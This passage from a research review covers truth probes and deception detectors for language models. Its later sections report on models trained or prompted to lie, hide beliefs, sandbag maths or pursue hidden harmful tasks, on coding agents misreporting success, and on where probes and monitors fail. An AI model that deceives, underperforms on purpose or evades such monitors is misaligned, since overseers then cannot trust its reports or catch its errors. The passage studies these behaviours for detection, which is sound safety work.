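log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They added a fixed multiple of each direction to the output of the feed-forward part of layer 15, at every token. The narrow directions raised the measure by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are tiny. If the measure uses natural logarithms, they multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93.

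The effects were larger (about +0.10 and −0.11) where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence but did not correct its mistakes. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely, without making the correct one more likely.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and that the sycophancy component does not help on factual questions. The narrow sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. They also suggest that a general direction may be a sum of narrow directions, and that only the narrow directions affect the output. A general direction could then be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

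The weak results may have a simpler explanation. This test adds the same vector whether the model is scoring the correct answer or the wrong one, and marking both as "true" gives the model no obvious reason to prefer the correct one. Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, changed the hidden states over one claim and asked the model to judge that claim.

### A scholar from 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these statements also moved towards "true".

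Removing the truth direction reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona raised endorsement from 5% to 65%, even the largest reduction would leave it at about 57%. If the direction carried the persona's influence to the answer, removing it should have brought most answers back to normal.

A probe at the position where the model produces its answer did little better. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The persona could be changing the probe's score and the answer separately, so they would agree without one causing the other. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and with light fine-tuning. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less confident of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

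### Planted falsehoods in Minerva-7B

Minerva-7B is a language model trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested it on 25 facts, using five prompts per fact that introduced the same falsehood in different ways. The model accepted falsehoods most often, 18 times out of 25, when the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in a question about the parliament building in "Australia's capital, Sydney". When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted between one and four of the 25.

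Davide and Collovà then looked for the correct answer inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a matrix that converts a middle-layer hidden state into scores for the words the model could go on to say. If the model stated the falsehood while the correct word ranked near the top of these scores, they called the answer suppressed. They compared several ablations on 25 suppressed answers:

| Direction removed | Correct answers restored |
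|---|---|
| The word for the planted falsehood | 11 of 25 |
| The word for the true answer | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 0 |
| A random direction | 0 |
| A truth probe's weight vector | 0 |

The truth probe, a logistic regression trained on 640 other prompts, was 77% accurate at layer 10. Davide and Collovà conclude that a signal can be decodable without controlling the model's output.

That conclusion is true in general, but the zero result for the truth probe is weak evidence for it. If the model did use this direction to tell true answers from false ones, removing it would make true answers less likely, so there would be no reason to expect the correct answer to return. A useful test would check whether ablation makes the model accept more falsehoods, or whether steering towards "true" restores correct answers. A logistic regression's weight vector is also a poor choice for ablation, for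 the reason given above. The success with the false word's direction is easier to interpret, because that edit directly reduces the model's tendency to produce that word.

### How comparable the interventions are

| Study | Model | Edit | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B and 70B | Add a direction at the end of a claim | Label the claim TRUE or FALSE |
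| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Add a direction at every token | Prefer a correct answer to a wrong one |
| Ghosh | Four model families | Remove truth directions | Judge old beliefs in character |
| Davide and Collovà | Minerva-7B | Remove a probe's weight vector | State a fact despite a planted falsehood |

The figures from these studies aren't directly comparable. An NIE of 0.85 and a 13% reduction both describe a share of an effect, but the first measures how far shifting the hidden state along a direction can move the answer, and the second measures how much the model depends on the direction removed. If the model stores the same information in several places, shifting along a direction can have a large effect even though removing it has a small one.

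The tasks also differ. A model can answer "Canberra" by recalling what is associated with "capital of Australia", without first judging whether "The capital is Canberra" is true. A truth direction might therefore affect how a model judges complete statements but have almost no effect on how it answers questions. This would reconcile the findings of Marks and Tegmark with those of Ying and colleagues.

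Ghosh's result is harder to reconcile, because those models also gave verdicts on claims. Ordinary verdicts may depend on the truth direction, while a persona may change the answer through a different mechanism, such as the direction for the prescribed answer. Applying both edits to the same statements, with and without the persona, would test this.

Some recent attempts to change behaviour succeed. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover computed a difference-of-means direction from hidden states over the answers and used it to detect deception that the models produced without being instructed to. Its AUROC within a scenario was between 0.84 and 0.97 in four models. Adding the same direction to the hidden states pushed the models towards honesty even when they were prompted to keep lying, and the effect grew with model size. This direction was for deception, not for the truth of plain statements,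 but the result shows that one direction can be used both to detect deception and to reduce it.

### Whether probes recover knowledge the output hides

Researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when they can identify the correct answer better from its hidden states than from its output. The result of this comparison depends heavily on how they read the output. They can use the answer the model writes, the probability it gives to each possible answer, or its reply when asked whether an answer is correct.

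Orgad and colleagues had a model answer each question thirty times and used a probe to pick one of the answers. This helped most on questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. For instance, a good probe could still pick the correct answer to the question about the French Canadian prime minister, where a majority vote fails.

*Inside-Out* (2025) measured a model's knowledge of a question as the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The study compared a probe with scores based on the model's output, for three models and four kinds of fact. The probe had the higher average in all 12 combinations, and also under a stricter measure of full knowledge, but the average gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best output-based score in every case was the probability of "true" when the researchers asked the model to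 check an answer, and this score accounts for Llama's small gap. Some of the knowledge that seems hidden is therefore knowledge that a model can use to check an answer but not to produce it.

A large gap can also come from how researchers read the output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, then chose the answer that scored highest along that direction. Across five models, this method was more accurate than the output by 9.7 to 32 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by about 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

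Armstrong and colleagues scored the model's output by the average log probability of each answer's tokens after the question, without showing the model the other options. By this measure, Qwen-2.5-7B got 48% of the science questions right, compared with 80% for the direction. A low score of this kind may reflect the measure more than what the model can express.

The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, where a model may give popular misconceptions a high probability, but those gains depended on training data from TruthfulQA itself. A direction from the science questions improved the TruthfulQA result by only 5 to 13 points in the three models tested, so much of the larger gain may come from features specific to TruthfulQA.

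The direction did not help choose between freely written answers. Using the science direction to pick from five answers to each trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer. Perfect selection would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the difference between short multiple-choice answers and longer generated ones. Orgad and colleagues avoided that problem by reading the exact answer token.

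Another way to settle the dispute is to measure how much the hidden state adds to other signals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to a combination of output-based signals raised AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060. In a task of telling whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the other signals were already close to perfect.

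*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the hidden state with a baseline built from features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. The hidden state improved predictions of correctness over this baseline by 2.4 percentage points overall but made them 2.5 points worse on obscure questions, and both differences were within the noise. The paper suggests that hidden states must reflect whether the model will refuse, because refusal is the model's own behavior, but need not represent whether its answer matches the world.

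The evidence for hidden knowledge is better for numbers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on hidden states to estimate economic statistics, using a few dozen labelled examples. In language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, these estimates were often more accurate than the figures the language model wrote, especially for less common statistics. Labels can help a linear model correct a consistent bias, which isn't the same as uncovering stored facts. But the approach was also more accurate than the written figures for statistics on which it had no labelled data.

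These studies support a modest version of the claim. Hidden states often add some information, and they add most when the wrong answer has the more likely wording. Large gaps are suspect unless the researchers also asked the model to check its answers.

### Whether the direction represents belief

Even a direction that the model uses might not represent truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe can succeed by finding any feature that matches the labels, such as "commonly believed". Researchers can make that explanation less likely by including popular misconceptions, which are commonly believed but false. "Accepted by experts" is harder to exclude, because researchers take their labels from what experts accept. Truth and expert acceptance would differ only on claims where the experts are wrong, and nobody has correct labels for those.

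High accuracy also isn't enough to identify the right feature. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a commentary on contrast-consistent search, notes that many different linear probes reach high accuracy and that even random probes can be fairly accurate.

A language model's behaviour gives limited evidence of what it believes. People reveal their beliefs in what they do as well as in what they say, but a language model only produces text. According to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a forum post on Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, everything in a prompt can also act as context that shapes the answer. This includes a request for the model's honest opinion, so no prompt can get around the problem and show what the model "really" thinks. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether models have beliefs as an open empirical question, because keeping track of what is true could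 help a model predict text.

In later work they proposed four requirements for a belief representation:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about things the model could be expected to know.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic, so a statement and its negation don't both count as true.
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it when producing its output.

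A probe can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a direction trained only on affirmative city statements can be accurate but fail on coherence, and Ghosh's directions follow the persona's verdicts closely but do badly on the use requirement. Each requirement can also be met to a greater or lesser degree, so the requirements don't set a threshold at which a signal becomes a belief.

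Role-play can test whether a model believes what it says in character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they did not believe. Both kinds are false today, so any difference in how probes score them must come from the persona. Truth probes scored the believed falsehoods as less clearly false. But the persona largely withdrew these claims when challenged, which suggests that the model had not adopted them in any lasting way.

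The study found a separate direction for the era's beliefs, nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's direction. This counts against the idea that the truth probe detects whatever the character's contemporaries would accept. The probe could still be detecting what is commonly believed today, because that feature still matches present-day truth.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set a more practical standard. They trained models to hide a belief, checked that the belief appeared in the models' written reasoning, and tested whether it carried over to new tasks. Many earlier test models don't meet this standard, so it is hard to interpret a probe's success or failure on them. Because the standard relies on written reasoning, it may miss beliefs that a model never puts into words.

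### The argument from Tarski's theorem

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can capture truth completely. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. English can describe a probe, so it can also express this sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

If the probe classifies the sentence as true, the sentence's claim about the score is wrong, so the sentence is false. If the probe classifies it as false, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong in both cases. The argument applies equally to neural networks and any other classifier that the language can describe, so it is not specific to directions, despite the title.

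Jansma tested paradoxical sentences of this kind on a small Qwen3.5-4B probe trained on 120 labelled sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary held-out sentences, but its scores for the paradoxical ones followed no clear pattern. The probe correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the cause.

Degrees of truth solve only part of the problem. If "This sentence is not true" has a truth score of x, it should also have a score of 1 − x, so a score of ½ is consistent. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1; otherwise, it is false and should score 0. Allowing only statements whose truth changes smoothly with the score would avoid this, but would exclude simple claims about cut-offs.

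The argument shows that no probe can classify every sentence correctly. A probe must misclassify sentences built around its own score, but the argument doesn't limit its accuracy on other sentences. A real probe gives the paradoxical sentence a definite score, so the sentence is either true or false, and the probe misclassifies it. A probe that can also output "neither" can avoid this error, but it leaves some true sentences unclassified.

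The argument doesn't apply to "The city of Paris is in France", because that sentence isn't about a probe. Tarski himself showed how to define truth for one language within a richer one, and no such contradiction arises for a probe restricted to sentences that don't mention its scores. The held-out sentences that Jansma's probe misclassified were arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". More training data or a later layer might correct those errors.

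The argument also doesn't apply directly to belief. Suppose the model doesn't believe the sentence "The belief probe classifies this sentence as not believed", and the probe classifies it correctly. The sentence is then true, but there is no contradiction, because a model can fail to believe something true.

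## Truth probes as lie detectors

A truth probe can at best show that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false. Whether a model that outputs this sentence is lying or just wrong depends on whether the model itself represents the sentence as false. Lie detection therefore faces the difficulties with belief described in the previous section.

### What counts as a lie

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false. Cooney and colleagues use nearly the same definition, but require the model to have this knowledge in the context where it makes the statement. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, unlike that of Ren and colleagues.

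In *Telling FIBS*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues aim to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, whether or not they are. If a model has stored Sydney as Australia's capital and answers "Canberra" to mislead someone, that is a knowing falsehood but not a lie by the first definition.

If a probe measured what a model represents as true, researchers could use it to detect lies by flagging the model's own statements that score low. But most truth probes are trained on easy facts, where the truth and the model's belief coincide, so good results on those facts can't show whether a probe measures truth or belief.

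Testing a lie detector requires examples in which someone has established what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence:

- **Context.** The conversation clearly shows the fact, for example in the output of a tool that the model has just used.
- **Neutral questioning.** The model states the fact once researchers remove the pressure to say something else.
- **Training.** The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. This covers well-known facts and also goals that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

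Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that much apparently deceptive behaviour could be a reflex. For example, a stick insect's body creates false beliefs in birds, but the insect has no plan to deceive them. Similarly, a model trained to deny something may have learned only which words to produce in response to a question. A role in the prompt may also change what the model believes during that conversation. If so, the model isn't lying when it contradicts what it says in another context.

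The labels in lie-detection datasets can be unreliable. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies by simple signs, such as the model changing its answer under pressure. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information. Cooney and colleagues checked a public dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B answers hazardous multiple-choice questions under pressure. Their checking model disputed the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers.

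### Three training targets

Researchers have trained lie-detecting probes on three kinds of label:

| Label | Training examples | Hidden states used | What the probe might learn instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | True and false sentences | The end of the claim | Likely wording or common belief |
| Did the prompt ask for honesty or deception? | The same unfinished facts after both kinds of prompt | The last few tokens of the unfinished fact | The instruction |
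| Did the model lie in its last answer? | Honest and lying answers, each followed by "Did you lie?" | The "yes" or "no" that follows | The word "yes" or "no" |

Truth labels, which mark whether a statement is true, are the easiest to obtain, but they don't show whether the model is the one making the claim. Instruction labels, which mark whether the model was told to lie, take its role as a speaker into account, but a model can ignore an instruction to lie, and it can also lie without being told to.

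With the follow-up question, the probe can be applied to a single, predictable token. Cooney and colleagues built their version, the Did-You-Lie probe, from questions about which country a famous city is in. System prompts told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and discarded honest answers followed by a false confession. In the remaining data, "yes" always follows a lie, while "no" can follow either a lie or an honest answer. A probe that only distinguished "yes" from "no" would therefore miss every lie the model stuck to.

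The wording of the question made little difference on average. Median accuracy across models was 0.82 for "Did you lie?" and 0.79 for questions asking whether the answer was honest or truthful. The gap could be much larger in individual models. With the "honest" wording, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead write the reply to the follow-up themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and subtract the probe's score after "No." from its score after "Yes." As a reply to "Did you respond truthfully?", "Yes." is a statement about the model's own answer, and it is false exactly when the model lied. Detecting a lie therefore becomes a matter of classifying that statement as true or false. If a probe for falsehoods gives 0.8 after "Yes." and 0.3 after "No.", the difference is 0.5, which suggests a lie. If something in the conversation raises both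 scores by 0.1, the difference stays the same.

### Probes trained on pairs of instructions

The best-known probe of the second kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). According to Cooney and colleagues, the method puts factual statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection after a system prompt that calls for honesty or deception. It cuts off the last five words of each statement and trains the probe on the last five remaining tokens, at one layer of the residual stream. The claim is still incomplete at those tokens, as with the instruction probes of Natarajan and colleagues, so the probe can learn only how the prompt changes the hidden states.

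A response's score is the average of the probe's scores over all the tokens of the model's answer, excluding any written reasoning. The cut-off is set to flag 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with harmless answers.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at this cut-off. For the role-playing dataset, one of their tests, Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled together, instead of the average scores of whole responses. With the cut-off described in the original paper, the probe caught 73.2% of lies in that dataset.

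The two percentiles can differ because long answers contribute more tokens to the pool. For example, if every token scores 0 in 98 honest answers of 200 tokens each, and every token scores 1 in two honest answers of five tokens each, only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score above 0. The 99th percentile of the tokens is then 0, but a cut-off just above 0 flags 2% of the answers. It is unclear whether this happened in the role-playing test. The correction moves only the cut-off, so it doesn't affect the probe's AUROC.

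Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a version that adds the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". According to Moustafa and colleagues, this version separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly in the original tests.

### Thirty-one models that lie on request

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published the broadest comparison so far. They tested four detectors:

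- **The instructed-pair probe**, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe.**
- **Unrelated questions.** After the answer, the model gets 50 yes-no questions that have nothing to do with it. A logistic classifier uses the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each one.
- **A judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation, including the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

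The two probes weren't always linear. For each model, the researchers used validation data to choose between difference of means, logistic regression and a small neural network.

The first test used 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions after one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that induce lying through pressure, role-play or a plain instruction. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

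All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The instructed-pair probe ranged from 0.64 on Qwen3-4B to 0.95 on three models, including Gemma 4 31B, with a median of 0.84. The judge reached 0.98 on several of the strongest models but was close to chance on models that don't write out their reasoning, such as Gemma-2-9B at 0.52. Some of the role-play answers may not have been lies, so Cooney and colleagues treat this test mainly as a way to compare detectors.

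### Thirteen models trained to hide something

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a flaw they want to study. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some were trained to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others make up citations on AI safety, or answer mathematics questions wrong on purpose when the questions are in English.

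The researchers counted a denial as a lie only if the model's reasoning showed the belief it denied. They also tested for the belief on tasks unlike the training data. For instance, a model that believes the user is a woman should use "allée", not "allé", when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. On such tasks, models trained from one base model showed the trained belief about gender 60% of the time, and those trained from the other showed it 78% of the time. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

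The table gives medians for the trained organisms and for the prompted lies of the models they came from.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the test included only lies where a check found that the model's reasoning revealed its belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. It would probably score lower on lies where the reasoning doesn't reveal the belief.

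The instructed-pair probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was hardly better than guessing. Part of the drop therefore comes from the cut-off, which was taken from Alpaca and didn't suit questions about a model's own behaviour. A better cut-off would recover some accuracy, but finding one would require labelled lies of the right kind.

The researchers tested whether fine-tuning or the subject of the lie caused the drop by putting the gender secret in the system prompt of a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The instructed-pair probe was still at chance (0.50), so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its lower score on the fine-tuned model seems to come from the fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident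 claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other evidence.

### How the kind of lie changes the result

Moustafa and colleagues trained their probes on examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Their logistic regression at two-thirds of the model's depth transferred very unevenly to the four kinds of lies from Liars' Bench. The next table adds results for a layer at one-fifth of the depth and for two other probes on the same Mistral model. The last column shows results for probes that use the hidden state after a follow-up question, trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

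| Kind of lie | Difference of means, early / late | Truth–polarity plane, early / late | Trained on the same kind, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.95 |

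Difference of means was usually the weakest of the linear probes. The truth–polarity probe also reversed in the last two rows, so confusion between truth and negation can't be the main cause of the reversal. The best layer depended on the type of lie, with wrong answers to hazardous questions easier to detect in early layers and false identities in later ones.

The last column shows that the two groups of answers can be separated well using the hidden states in every case, though the separation may reflect something other than honesty. Moustafa and colleagues call these figures an optimistic upper bound.

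Mislabelled answers could pull an AUROC towards 0.5, but they are unlikely to produce 0.14. The denials of hazardous knowledge must differ from the training lies in some consistent way. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that a direct fabrication and a denial made under safety pressure have opposite representations. The probes may instead have learned to detect something like a departure from the expected answer. That would explain the reversal, because a chat model's safety training makes denial the expected reply. Such reversals are common. In EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, all five linear probes reversed significantly on at least one new dataset.

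The kind of lie in the training data also mattered, but the best kind varied between test sets. At the later layer, training on fabrications worked best for false identities, and training on omissions for both hazardous sets. Training without DolusChat worked best for the gender secret. The mixture of all three kinds was never the best.

The study also tested probes on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-27B, with about the same results as on ordinary hidden states. For logistic regression, AUROC stayed at 0.67 on false identities and fell from 0.51 to 0.46 on the gender secret. Difference of means improved on false identities, from 0.53 to 0.63, but hardly at all elsewhere.

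### Larger and more varied training data

The weak transfer could mean that lies share no general feature, or that the training data were too narrow. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the second explanation in October 2026 with FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. It includes false statements about facts, deception games, misreported tool results and many answers to follow-up questions. Half the conversations contain a knowing falsehood, which a reader can nearly always recognize from the context or common knowledge. The researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

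The researchers trained four kinds of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from up to six layers, and the most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across both tokens and layers. They tested the probes on agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After every action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"

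The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, one of two collections of such tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that reads only the agent's visible actions. Linear probes were nearly as good on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they reached 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two probes that combine many tokens and layers.

Results kept improving up to the full training set of about 153,000 conversations. Every smaller training set in this experiment drew equally from all 28 sources, so the improvement came from more data and not from more variety. Other studies that added variety to small datasets found little benefit:

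- Cooney and colleagues retrained the instructed-pair probe on the more varied prompts of Natarajan and colleagues. Median balanced accuracy went from 0.84 to 0.81.
- Natarajan and colleagues themselves, in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), gained 0.032 in AUROC by choosing one probe for every dataset. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gained 0.108.
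- Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole Gemma models to answer "Did you lie?", with about 5,000 examples per group of lies. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, and combining datasets didn't help.

Variety may help only with far more data, or the difference may come from the larger models and better probes. No experiment has yet varied the number of sources while keeping the amount of data fixed.

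Hollinsworth and colleagues also retested seven of the AI Security Institute's organisms, plus one of their own, to see whether the probe could distinguish a false denial of the model's actual goal from a true denial of a goal it doesn't have, without being shown any reasoning. The axial probe's median AUROC was 0.908, well above the 0.75 in the original study, though the two studies used different questions and selected answers differently. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight organisms.

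A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model itself gave to the admitting and denying replies, did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. The probe therefore adds little information beyond the model's output probabilities in these organisms.

The probe did worst on the model that underperforms in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model doesn't believe it has the hidden goal unless something reminds it, and the AUROC did rise to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but if every failure counts as evidence that the model had no belief, no result could count against the probe. The institute's evidence for the belief came from reasoning about mathematics problems, so the model could still lack the belief when someone simply asks about its goals.

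FIBS consists largely of artificial situations, and only 5.5% of its conversations contain reasoning. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed it with *SynthDeception*, a fully synthetic dataset of more realistic scenarios in which agents work in several domains. It is used to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes. Synthetic scenarios let researchers control the subject and setting, but the lies are still ones that someone designed.

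### When lies are rare

AUROC measures how often a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest answer, so it doesn't account for how common lies are. In use, honest answers may outnumber lies by fifty to one or more, and then even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some of these may have been mistakes rather than lies, but 2% is a reasonable base rate for a calculation. At that rate, 200 of 10,000 sessions would contain a lie. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores are normally distributed with the same variance for sessions with and without a lie, the means of the two groups are √2 × 1.645 = 2.33 standard deviations apart.

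| Cut-off | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the averages | 176 of 200 | 1,200 of 9,800 | 13% |
| 1% of honest sessions flagged | 100 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | 51% |

At the first cut-off, seven out of eight alarms are false. The second removes most of the false alarms but misses half the lies. If only one session in a thousand contained a lie, the second cut-off would catch 5 of the 10 lies in 10,000 sessions and raise about 100 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in twenty would then be correct, although the AUROC would still be 0.95.

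Two detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore differ greatly in practical value. On the largest Qwen model in the SHADE-Arena and BashArena tests, one of the FIBS probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor at a 1% false-alarm rate, a much wider gap than one would expect from their AUROCs. However, the researchers set the cut-offs for this rate on the test data, and a cut-off chosen in advance may flag more or less than 1% of honest steps.

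A probe's false-alarm rate can be much higher per session than per step. If a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate per step checks 50 steps and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of completely honest sessions. Real errors tend to cluster within sessions, which would lower that figure, but a rate measured on single answers can't be assumed to hold for long tasks without testing it there.
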